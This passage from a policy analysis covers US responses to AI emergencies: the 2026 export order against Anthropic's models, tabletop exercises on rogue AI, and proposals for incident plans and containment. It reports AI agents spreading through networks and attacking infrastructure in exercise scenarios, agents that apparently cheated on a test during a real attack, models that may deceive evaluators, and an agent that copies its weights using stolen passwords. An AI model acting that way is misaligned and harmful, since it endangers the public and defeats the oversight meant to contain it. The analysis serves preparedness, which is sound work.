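Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as to a user in Toronto, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic already blocked users in China, but it couldn't tell a user's citizenship from an internet connection. Many businesses had also built the models into their own software, so a request from an American company's account might come from a foreign employee or an automated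 system working for one. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, and the order took effect immediately. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have built a passport check and kept serving Americans.

The legal basis was weak. Lutnick cited two authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia, so it is hard to apply to a user such as a Dutch accountant. Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export.

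Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to an export because a foreign competitor can distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the rules don't count it as an export when a company gives a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code. Distillation is similarly laborious.

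Rozenshtein was less critical of the government and thought its legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

### Defenders and allies

More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross within two days. They complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a White House cyber official under President Biden, told the same outlet that defenders had only a short time to fix their systems before attackers learned to use frontier AI well, and that the order left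 them even less. But Anthropic's older models stayed available, and there is no public sign that the shutdown allowed an attack to succeed.

Some NSA analysts also lost access to Mythos 5 because of the order, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). An official said that the agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because they got it through Project Glasswing. If the NSA did push for the controls, it seems not to have checked how they would affect its own staff.

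Allied governments lost access too. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points to an inconsistency with NSPM-11, which Trump had signed a week before the order. In it he insisted that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American national security staff depend on, yet the order made Anthropic cut off America's allies.

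Politicians and other public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called for more control over their countries' access to AI. People in the allied cyber community called the order an own goal, although the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that trust between European and American cyber specialists had survived it.

### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. In an interview published that Friday, Trump said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat, but the controls stayed in place for another 11 days.

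On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and customers got both models back the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. DW lists three promises Anthropic made in return for the withdrawal: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change. Spencer Fane's *When the Models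 Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) notes that he set no criteria for bringing them back, and that the promises bind only Anthropic.

The restrictions on Anthropic seem to have made other developers more willing to cooperate with the government. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau can restrict their models if they don't follow the process in Trump's June order, which is supposed to be voluntary.

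### Whether a designated lead would have helped

Nobody had named a lead for this kind of incident, and many officials and agencies took part. The table draws mainly on Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) and S&P Global.

| Official or agency | Part in the dispute |
|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Took Amazon's warning, though he does not oversee AI testing |
| Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Signed the order, the partial release and the withdrawal |
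| CAISI | Held technical meetings and tested Fable's safeguards |
| National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross | Held technical meetings of his own |
| NSA | Reportedly pushed for controls before Fable's release |
| CIA and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios | Arranged to meet Anthropic after the shutdown |
| State, Defense and Energy departments | Had no formal say, because Commerce held no interagency review |

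Lutnick led the response in practice because he had a legal power he could use that night. Other officials also wanted influence. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

Members of Congress couldn't tell who was responsible either. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick who had evaluated the model, who would decide when to restore access, and whether he had followed the interagency process in the law on emerging technologies, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters don't require that process. In August, five senators were still asking which agencies make these decisions.

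If Trump had put CAISI in charge of such incidents in May, Amazon and the other companies would have known whom to call, and Jassy's report would not have reached the Treasury by chance. CAISI's staff could have spent the Friday testing Amazon's prompts on Fable and a few other public models. If their results had matched Anthropic's, they would have had a strong argument for giving the company a week to fix the problem. A lead agency that consulted other agencies before acting would probably also have learned that the NSA was using Mythos, and it could have warned allied governments.

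It might not have changed the decision, though. The administration already distrusted Anthropic and had threatened it with export controls, and a small testing centre would have struggled to overrule two cabinet secretaries. If Trump had named Lutnick as the lead instead, Lutnick would still have signed the letter. And if Anthropic had still refused to pull the model, any lead would have had to use the same blunt export rules or one of the other doubtful powers.

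A lead would not have made the response much faster, either, since it took only about a day. The bigger problem was that officials didn't have to test Amazon's claim or show Anthropic their evidence before they acted. Gold quotes Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement specialist at George Washington University, who accepts that national security requires discretion but objects to "the absence of any meaningful process". Requiring officials to check whether weaker models could do the same thing would probably have helped more in June than naming a lead, and the check might have taken an afternoon.

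## What have crisis exercises found?

Crisis exercises suggest that officials in an AI emergency would lack basic facts and a plan for acting on them. In exercises that RAND ran about an uncontrolled AI, the right response seemed to depend on who was behind the attack, which the participants didn't know. They also wanted to shut down machines but had no good way to do it. The exercises reveal much less about who would lead, because RAND had already assigned someone to run the meeting and the participants didn't have to decide who was in charge.

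Most of these are tabletop exercises, in which an organiser describes a crisis, the participants discuss how they would respond, and the organiser then usually escalates the scenario.

### What the government has rehearsed

CISA held the first federal tabletop exercise on AI in June 2024. More than 50 experts from US agencies, foreign governments and companies took part for four hours, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA says they faced a cybersecurity incident in an AI-enabled system and worked through how their organisations would share information and respond together. The scenario was about existing threats, so it was very different from a frontier model escaping its developer.

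CISA learned whom to contact at each company when something went wrong with AI. This result was modest but the most useful, because a duty officer would need those contacts if an emergency began overnight.

CISA ran a second exercise that September. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency used the two exercises to look for ways to share information and work with companies on AI incidents that differ from ordinary hacking. It used the lessons to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook has checklists of what a company should tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and it explains what CISA will do with the information, which companies share voluntarily.

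The playbook could have helped Hugging Face report the July 2026 attack, but it would not have helped anyone decide who should phone the AI developers or ask one of them to stop its tests, because it is a guide to sharing information and doesn't put anyone in charge. A list of contacts also goes out of date as people change jobs, and CISA has since lost many of its staff. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said that without the agency, the Super Intelligence Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

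The National Level Exercise, a much larger federal exercise, began in April 2026. It appears to be a general test of whether federal, state and private organisations can coordinate their response to a disaster, not a test about AI. Legis1 reports that the Congressional Research Service found no formal federal system for tracking the lessons of such exercises. Several agencies also run their own national drills without coordinating them. If an exercise exposed a dispute over who leads an AI response, there might be nobody responsible for settling it.

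In July 2026, House members also took part in a war game about a crisis over Taiwan, in which they had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The attackers used AI, but they were a foreign state. This is an easier case than an AI that nobody controls, because the military and the intelligence agencies have spent decades preparing for attacks by foreign states.

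### An uncontrolled AI in Los Angeles

RAND has published the most detailed results on loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

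At the start, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The participants have to decide how to respond without knowing who is responsible, and how to prevent another attack. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and they don't communicate. The participants then have to decide what to do differently.

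Participants' answers depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that would ideally include China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the US would need China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The president could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could do serious damage.

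The participants did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The all-hazards argument rests on the same reasoning, which applies to much of the response in the first week.

In every run, participants wanted to shut down the riskiest machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since a command might not work on a compromised machine.

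In every run, participants also wanted to fight back once they knew that AI agents were responsible, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others replied that civilians could easily wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

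Smith and colleagues turned these discussions into a list of seven capabilities and five playbooks that the government might develop. The list includes a team that can analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, backup systems for food, finance and health care, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. Some items were not direct requests, because RAND's notetakers also recorded what participants' remarks implied would be useful. Participants said they wanted a response plan. They were much less sure what form the analysis team should take, and whether it should belong to the government or come from a partnership with AI companies.

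### A virus, a crime wave and a race with China

RAND has also tested an AI-enabled biological emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI helped to design, which starts a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to get similar weapons.

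The participants disagreed about whether AI had changed the biological threat fundamentally or only made it worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their top priority was better surveillance and early warning, which would help against any outbreak. In the Los Angeles scenario, by contrast, people badly wanted to know the cause. This difference fits the existing plans, which cover an outbreak much better than a runaway AI.

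*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. The officials' own government had funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

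The European officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a lesser problem for the cybersecurity agencies. They had no independent way to measure the model's risks, so they relied on whatever the developer chose to tell them. In the second half of the exercise, another organisation released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government could not control that model because anyone could download and run it. Shamir and colleagues concluded that governments should agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a crisis, and should be able to evaluate models themselves.

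A third RAND scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), is more about competition than emergency response. In each of its six runs, China launches a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. An American company then announces that it has built AGI first and asks for the government's support. The participants had to judge whether either claim was true. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act so fast that the government would have to skip its normal procedures.

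None of these three RAND scenarios is mainly about theft. They help somewhat with deciding what to do once several groups have a dangerous capability, but very little with how to respond in the first hours after a developer discovers that its model weights have been stolen.

### Smaller exercises, and some that were only meetings

Several other organisations have run exercises with less detailed results. In January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought together public safety officials to discuss AI threats to emergency services. *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* quotes the group's director calling the discussions a wake-up call for government. He may well be right, but his reaction is weak evidence because the group existed to persuade the government to take AI threats seriously.

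On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation alongside a symposium in Washington. Participants worked through crisis scenarios about AI and national security, according to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). That spring, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise on the same subject, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

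The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, says it works with federal officials, congressional staff and state agencies to "stress-test" how existing AI laws would handle a national security crisis. Its description of this work includes no dates, scenarios or results. The organisation argues that no federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold, but it does not present this as a finding from the tests.

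The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu together with experts to discuss how the government could prepare for the misuse of AI or a loss of control. The participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could pose serious national security risks. But this was a meeting rather than an exercise, so they did not have to choose between bad options under time pressure, which is the main reason for running an exercise.

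### What the companies are preparing for

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately working through a different problem, which is how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a large cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected such an attack within six to 12 months of October 2026.

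The planners assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut AI down, but would struggle because so much of the economy now depends on building it. So the companies are mainly trying to educate members of Congress before an emergency happens. They also want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards.

OpenAI said that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement does not rule out drills that are more technical, and the companies probably run some, given what happened in July. But the exercises Curi describes would not help a duty officer find the engineer who can switch off a model. They might make Congress act faster after a disaster, though in a direction the companies had helped to choose.

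### Comparing the results

Published results contain little about who participants thought was in charge. RAND's Los Angeles exercise begins with the cabinet-level officials already in one room and the National Security Advisor leading the discussion. The European officials also played members of a cabinet. In a real emergency, the hard part may come earlier, when four agencies have each had a separate phone call and nobody has called a meeting. An organiser could test this by putting the players in separate rooms, giving each a different part of the information, and seeing who takes charge.

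The exercises don't show how long officials would take to recognise an AI cause. In the Los Angeles scenario it takes a week because RAND wrote it that way. The participants considered a rogue AI among the possible culprits from the beginning, but they had come to an exercise about AI, and a real duty officer would have less reason to think of it. The European officials knew from the start which model the criminals were using.

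When participants discussed powers, they mostly talked about practical and military options, such as disconnecting data centres, disabling robots or deterring China. None of the 12 items on RAND's list is a legal power to order a company to shut down a model. This omission matters because no existing law clearly gives the government that power. Participants may have assumed that the president could find a way, or left the question to lawyers who weren't there. In Europe, the organisers saw public funding and government contracts as ways to make a developer share information, though these would be of little use against an open-weight model.

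The most consistent finding is that participants lacked information they wanted. People in RAND's American exercises wanted to know who had attacked, whether more attacks were coming, which infrastructure to disconnect first and how much damage their own emergency measures would do. In Europe they wanted a second opinion on the developer's model, and in the AGI scenario they wanted to check a company's claims. In all these cases, private companies would hold much of the answer. This is probably the most reliable finding, since it appeared in different countries and quite different scenarios.

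### How far to trust them

The groups were small and unrepresentative. RAND's four Los Angeles runs had 50 participants, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations and 17 were current or former government officials. Seven of the officials had held top posts. In the third run, 11 of the 12 participants were analysts, nine of them junior. Only the fourth run was made up entirely of current and former officials. Many of the people invited already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so a real cabinet would probably know less about it.

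The design also makes some of the findings hard to avoid. RAND reported that capabilities and plans were missing, but it had written the scenario to expose such gaps and told its notetakers to look for them. It emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large. RAND's staff also wrote the options that participants discussed and adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. Several of the work's donors are well known for funding research on AI risk, though RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

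No AI developer played itself in the Los Angeles exercise. CISA's exercises included developers but concentrated on sharing information. These exercises provided little practice for what might be the most important conversation in a real emergency, in which an official asks a developer to switch off its main product.

Most of the evidence also remains private. By October 2025, the series had included 52 runs of nine scenarios and taken more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, according to Girven, who writes about it for RAND. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. The three reports on Los Angeles, the virus and the race with China cover 20 runs in total. The unpublished runs may have gone much the same way, but some could have gone better, and it would be useful to learn from any group that handled the crisis smoothly.

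Smith and colleagues call their RAND report an initial view and plan to repeat the exercise with some of the missing capabilities supplied. That would be a much better test of how much those capabilities help. If participants still disagreed after they knew who had attacked, faster attribution would be less valuable than it now seems.

Well-designed exercises can predict real failures. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a simulated flu pandemic that involved a dozen states and many federal agencies. Participants performed their actual jobs over several days and were confused about which federal agency was in charge. Nobody had fixed this problem when the COVID-19 pandemic began a few months later. The health department led the federal response until the White House handed operations to FEMA in March 2020.

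### Whether the incidents of 2026 matched

The July attack on Hugging Face supports the finding about attribution. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack nine days after the first break-in, close to the week in RAND's script. But Hugging Face could lock the attackers out without knowing whose agents they were. At that scale, the steps that make sense against any attacker were enough for the victim, and attribution mattered mainly for stopping the agents at their source.

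The European officials worried that a developer would give them a biased account of its model, which assumes that the developer knows what the model is doing. July was worse than the exercises in this respect, because for more than a week OpenAI did not know what its model was doing. Independent experts in government would also have had trouble finding out, unless they could see the company's logs.

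With the June order, officials got two of Anthropic's models taken offline about a day after a company complained, and they published no test of the complaint. This fits less well with the exercises, which might lead a reader to expect officials to wait for better information. Participants in Los Angeles who weren't sure whether more attacks were coming said the uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive, which may help explain the order. Missing information can therefore make a government act too soon as well as too late, and a plan should probably guard against both.

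The real incidents are better evidence about leadership than the exercises. In June, several agencies dealt with Anthropic separately, with no facilitator to bring them together.

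## What would an AI emergency plan contain?

An AI emergency plan would set out how officials learn of a problem, how bad it must be before they act, who takes charge, how they stop the AI, and how they decide that the danger is over. Researchers have proposed most of these parts since 2024, but no public document seems to combine them into a plan a duty officer could follow. Most of the proposals call for early reporting and regular drills, but they differ on what should trigger a response and whether the law should force developers to report. The government can't yet bring in outside experts fast enough to carry out any of these proposals.

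The proposals address different problems. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues worked through three scenarios (loss of control, stolen weights and a bioweapon) and listed what the government lacked in each. Gruetzemacher dealt only with loss of control, as did Somani and colleagues at RAND. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a law modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biology. Hersman (2026), a former head of the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, proposed in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* a classified centre where companies and intelligence agencies would exchange warnings.

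### Noticing a problem and calling it an emergency

The developer will usually see the first signs of an emergency, and the proposals differ on how far the government should rely on the developer. Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to interview developers' employees regularly and place auditors inside the companies, like resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also wanted a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In their loss-of-control scenario, some employees are worried about a new system but don't know whom in government to call. Somani and colleagues would add protection for whistleblowers and have governments track computing resources.

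None of this solves the technical problem that a model may behave differently when people are testing it. In the scenario from Wasil and colleagues, the evaluators admit that they couldn't tell whether the system was lying to them. Somani and colleagues report that experts also disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control and what the best warning signs are. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework and argues that a response should still work when detection is poor. That is a sensible aim, but a response that begins with a phone call can't start until somebody notices a problem.

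Once somebody has noticed a problem, officials need a clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that no such thresholds existed for a loss of control. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA were still leaving a severity scale to future work.

Ortega has the most precise proposal. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose a national security risk. One claim might be that the model can't help a technical user with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident. If such a user exploited a flaw with the model's help, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was hurt.

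This scheme catches near-misses and adjusts to each new model. But the developer writes the claims, so a company that kept them vague would have fewer incidents to report. Ortega also limits the scheme to publicly released models, although he says it could in principle cover internal ones. As written, the scheme would have missed much of what happened at OpenAI in July, which mostly involved an internal model.

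Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes, numbered 0 to 2, but defines them largely by the countermeasures each would justify. This helps with planning countermeasures but is less useful to an official who has to pick a class based only on a phone call from a worried engineer. The dollar threshold from Stix and colleagues has the same weakness. A few coarse levels would probably be enough to begin with; China's emergency law uses four for natural disasters and accidents.

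### Telling the government

Ortega would require a developer to notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the model and make all relevant developers fix the weakness it found. It could also demand documents and some access to the model's inner workings.

Hersman wants companies to report too, but she would rely on trust. Her AI Threat Fusion Center would collect information from companies and give them classified intelligence. A firewall would stop officials from using what companies reported to punish a company or prosecute anyone, and companies that reported in good faith would get some protection from lawsuits. Companies would share suspicious patterns and dangerous outputs, but not logs that identified users.

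There is a strong argument for legally protecting companies that share warnings. A company that warns others about a dangerous weapons-related finding may break export-control law by describing it, so its lawyers may well advise it to keep quiet. Rival developers that pool information also risk violating antitrust law. A reporting duty wouldn't remove either problem unless Congress changed those laws or wrote exceptions.

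Still, a company that had just lost control of a model would have good reasons to stay silent, and there is little trust between AI companies and the government. Hersman herself describes the June dispute over Anthropic's models as a "pickup game" in which both sides invented the rules as they went. It seems better to combine a duty to report with protection for companies that do. Aviation, one of the fields Ortega takes as a model, offers a way to do that, because one agency investigates crashes and another writes the rules. An AI developer might speak more freely to an investigator who couldn't fine it.

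They also leave open where the report should go. *After Mythos*, a playbook from the think tank IAPS, would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the federal hub for information on AI risks, working with CAISI. Hersman hasn't decided where to house her centre, but she models it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of the same office. Either hub would suit a report about foreign spies. But the first call about a runaway agent should go to somebody who can get a server disconnected, and an intelligence hub may not be the fastest way to reach that person.

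### Taking charge and stopping the system

The proposals give the least detail about who would command the response. Wasil and colleagues asked for clearer responsibilities and an AI emergency unit, but the unit would forecast, coordinate and alert the president's security advisers rather than run the response. Ortega refers throughout to "a government agency". The Center for a New American Security would give the lead to CAISI. The Super Intelligence Force might claim the lead, although DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, describes its 120-day task as analysing and reporting on AI's risks and opportunities.

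There is much more on containment. Gruetzemacher argues that the right measures depend on whether the AI is actively resisting control. If it is, it will adapt to whatever responders do, so they need a planned series of increasingly drastic steps. If the trouble is accidental, for example because many AI systems are reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, it should stop once something breaks the connection. He compares the second kind of measure to the automatic halts on stock exchanges and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. His examples for each class are:

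| Class | If the AI is resisting control | If the cause is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, deploying other AIs against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval at set points |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying it computing power, working with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on computing |
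| 2 | Shutting down power and production, even at catastrophic cost | Shutdowns in several countries at once, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

Responders may not know which column an incident belongs in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be resisting control, but they were apparently trying to cheat on a test. This confusion matters little at Class 0, because isolating the system is a good first step in both cases, but it matters a great deal in higher classes. An automatic switch that wrongly stopped one developer's test would cost some money, while one that wrongly divided the national network could cut off hospitals. Automatic measures therefore belong mainly on the developer's own machines, where they are also cheapest to build.

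It is uncertain how well these measures would work against a very capable system. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher therefore focuses much of his effort on making a shutdown survivable, for example with food supplies and spare power. Part of his argument is that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect the harm to be manageable.

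The playbook from Stix and colleagues deals mostly with measures to take before an incident. They recommend that organisations check where they are using an AI system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, then cut that access and those permissions to the minimum. These steps are preventive, but the resulting list would also help responders decide where to look first.

### The public, the recovery and the drills

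None of the ten recommendations from Wasil and colleagues, and no step in Ortega's three phases, is about informing the public. This omission matters because hosting companies and ordinary security staff can look for a runaway agent only if somebody tells them about it. An agent with internet access could also read a public announcement, so officials could send technical details privately to the people who need them and publish a short statement the same day. The lead agency speaks for the government in most large domestic incidents, and there is no obvious reason to do it differently here.

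Gruetzemacher advises removing the threat before relaxing containment. This may be simple after an accident, when responders might only have to disable the channel through which the systems were coordinating. If an AI resists, nobody can prove that no copy remains, so a plan has to specify how much searching is enough. The proposals don't set a threshold, and any threshold would be partly arbitrary.

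Nearly everyone writing about these plans recommends drills. Somani and colleagues direct their recommendation to developers, while Hersman wants developers and officials to practise both routine information sharing and crisis response together. Joint drills seem more valuable because the two sides could rehearse a shutdown request.

### Finding the experts

The government needs surge capacity, the ability to bring in outside experts within days, because most people who understand frontier models work outside the government. CAISI and the national laboratories have small, busy teams, while the leading developers employ hundreds of safety and security researchers. The government could hardly afford to keep hundreds of specialists on private-sector salaries in case of an emergency, and their knowledge would soon be out of date if they stopped working on frontier models. *Building AI Surge Capacity*,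 a report from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines how to bring in outside experts for a crisis.

At present it takes months. LawAI found that even the expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six, and that each of the three most promising has a serious flaw:

- The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow people and share the cost with their employer, but it excludes for-profit companies, including the AI developers.
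- An agency can appoint a company's engineer as an expert or consultant, but the engineer can't do work that regular employees already do.
- Schedule A, which lets agencies skip some normal hiring steps, allows a wider range of work but no cost-sharing, so the expert may have to take a large pay cut.

Security clearances take even longer. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest levels can take more than a year. Only US citizens can get them, which rules out a significant share of the AI experts working in America. Past drug use may deter or disqualify others. Hersman thinks a small core of cleared experts is realistic, with one-off briefings for other people and less classified versions of the intelligence.

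Many AI researchers own shares or options in their employer, which can create a conflict of interest under federal ethics rules. Few would sell them for a two-week appointment. The rules exist for good reason, since an engineer with OpenAI stock shouldn't be advising on whether to switch off Anthropic's best model. The employer may also refuse to lend its security staff during a crisis, when it needs them most.

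LawAI made six recommendations. The quickest is for agencies to list the experts they already have. Agencies could also sign "zero-hour" contracts that keep outside specialists on call, and invest in hiring managers who can tell good candidates from bad ones. Slower options include a new hiring authority and faster clearances. The most ambitious is a national AI reserve corps, whose members would be vetted and cleared in advance, train together, and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. LawAI thinks the corps is the only one of the six that might fill the gap in expertise by itself.

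In NSPM-11, Trump ordered something similar, the AI National Security Strategic Reserve. He gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, until 3 October 2026 to work with the Secretary of Homeland Security to "initiate efforts to establish" it. This deadline is easy to satisfy, since holding a meeting could count as initiating efforts. The order has no details on how the reserve would recruit, pay or call up its members.

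On 1 December the personnel agency briefly published a draft recruitment site, scout.gov. Wolfram (2026), in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*, relays The Washington Sun's account of the page. Reservists would keep their jobs and advise Defense Department leaders during emergencies on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. They would need to be US citizens with security clearances, and would probably become special government employees, a temporary status. They wouldn't advise on matters tied to their own employers. A spokesperson confirmed that staff had posted the draft in error and that it reflected Trump's order.

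The draft keeps clearances from delaying a call-up, but it does so by excluding most of the people who would be useful. It also has the reserve serve the Defense Department, a narrower role than Trump's order allows, and a runaway agent in a private data centre would more likely be a problem for the FBI or CISA. The rule on employers is right, and it gives up less help than it might seem to, because the affected company's engineers would be working on the problem from inside the company anyway. The agency was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules, and there is no sign that the reserve has any members yet.

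Others doubt the whole approach. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told the Sun that the government has lost so many of its own technical staff that it needs more than a "band aid" of outside advisers. She is probably right that a reservist needs a competent official to report to. The administration had hired about 500 engineers for two-year terms through a separate programme, Tech Force, by mid-November, according to Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*. They could help agencies use outside advice, but they aren't a reserve. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* suggested adding one, with members who would keep their private-sector careers.

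### An agent that may have copied itself

The hypothetical plan below combines these ideas. No agency has adopted it, and its timings assume that nearly everybody cooperates. It has two levels. An *alert* requires only that an AI has done something unauthorised and the developer can't confirm that it has stopped. An *emergency* requires good evidence that a copy of the AI is outside the developer's control or that somebody has been hurt.

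At 2:10 a.m. on a Tuesday, a developer's incident commander, an engineer with the authority to stop any model, calls the federal hotline. During a test, an agent used stolen passwords to reach three outside servers and sent them a lot of data. The duty officer asks whether the agent is still running and whether the data included the model's weights. The commander thinks the agent has stopped but doesn't know about the weights. The duty officer declares an alert.

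The weights matter because an agent has two parts, the model and a much smaller program that gives the model its tasks and carries out its commands. If the agent copied only the program, the copy still depends on the developer's servers, and the developer can disable it by cancelling its access. Cancelling access would not disable a copy that includes the weights.

By 2:40 the federal incident director, a senior official at whichever agency has the lead, is on a call with the developer, the FBI, CISA and a model analyst from CAISI. The developer cancels every password and key the agent could have reached, blocks large outgoing transfers and saves the logs. At 3:30 the analyst and the engineers conclude that some of the weights got out, perhaps all of them, and the director declares an emergency.

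The FBI wants to leave the servers running and see who logs in. The plan's default is to disconnect first and investigate from the saved disks, unless the director decides otherwise in writing. CISA's liaison calls the two American hosting companies, and by 5:00 both have disconnected the machines. One machine holds only the program, and the other has about 60% of the weights, which is too little to run the model. The third server is abroad, and nobody there is answering the phone.

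At 6:00 the director briefs the White House, and CISA privately sends other cloud companies the technical signs to look for. At 11:00 the director's spokesperson tells the public that an AI agent reached outside computers, that most of them are offline and that the search continues. The spokesperson doesn't say where the last server is.

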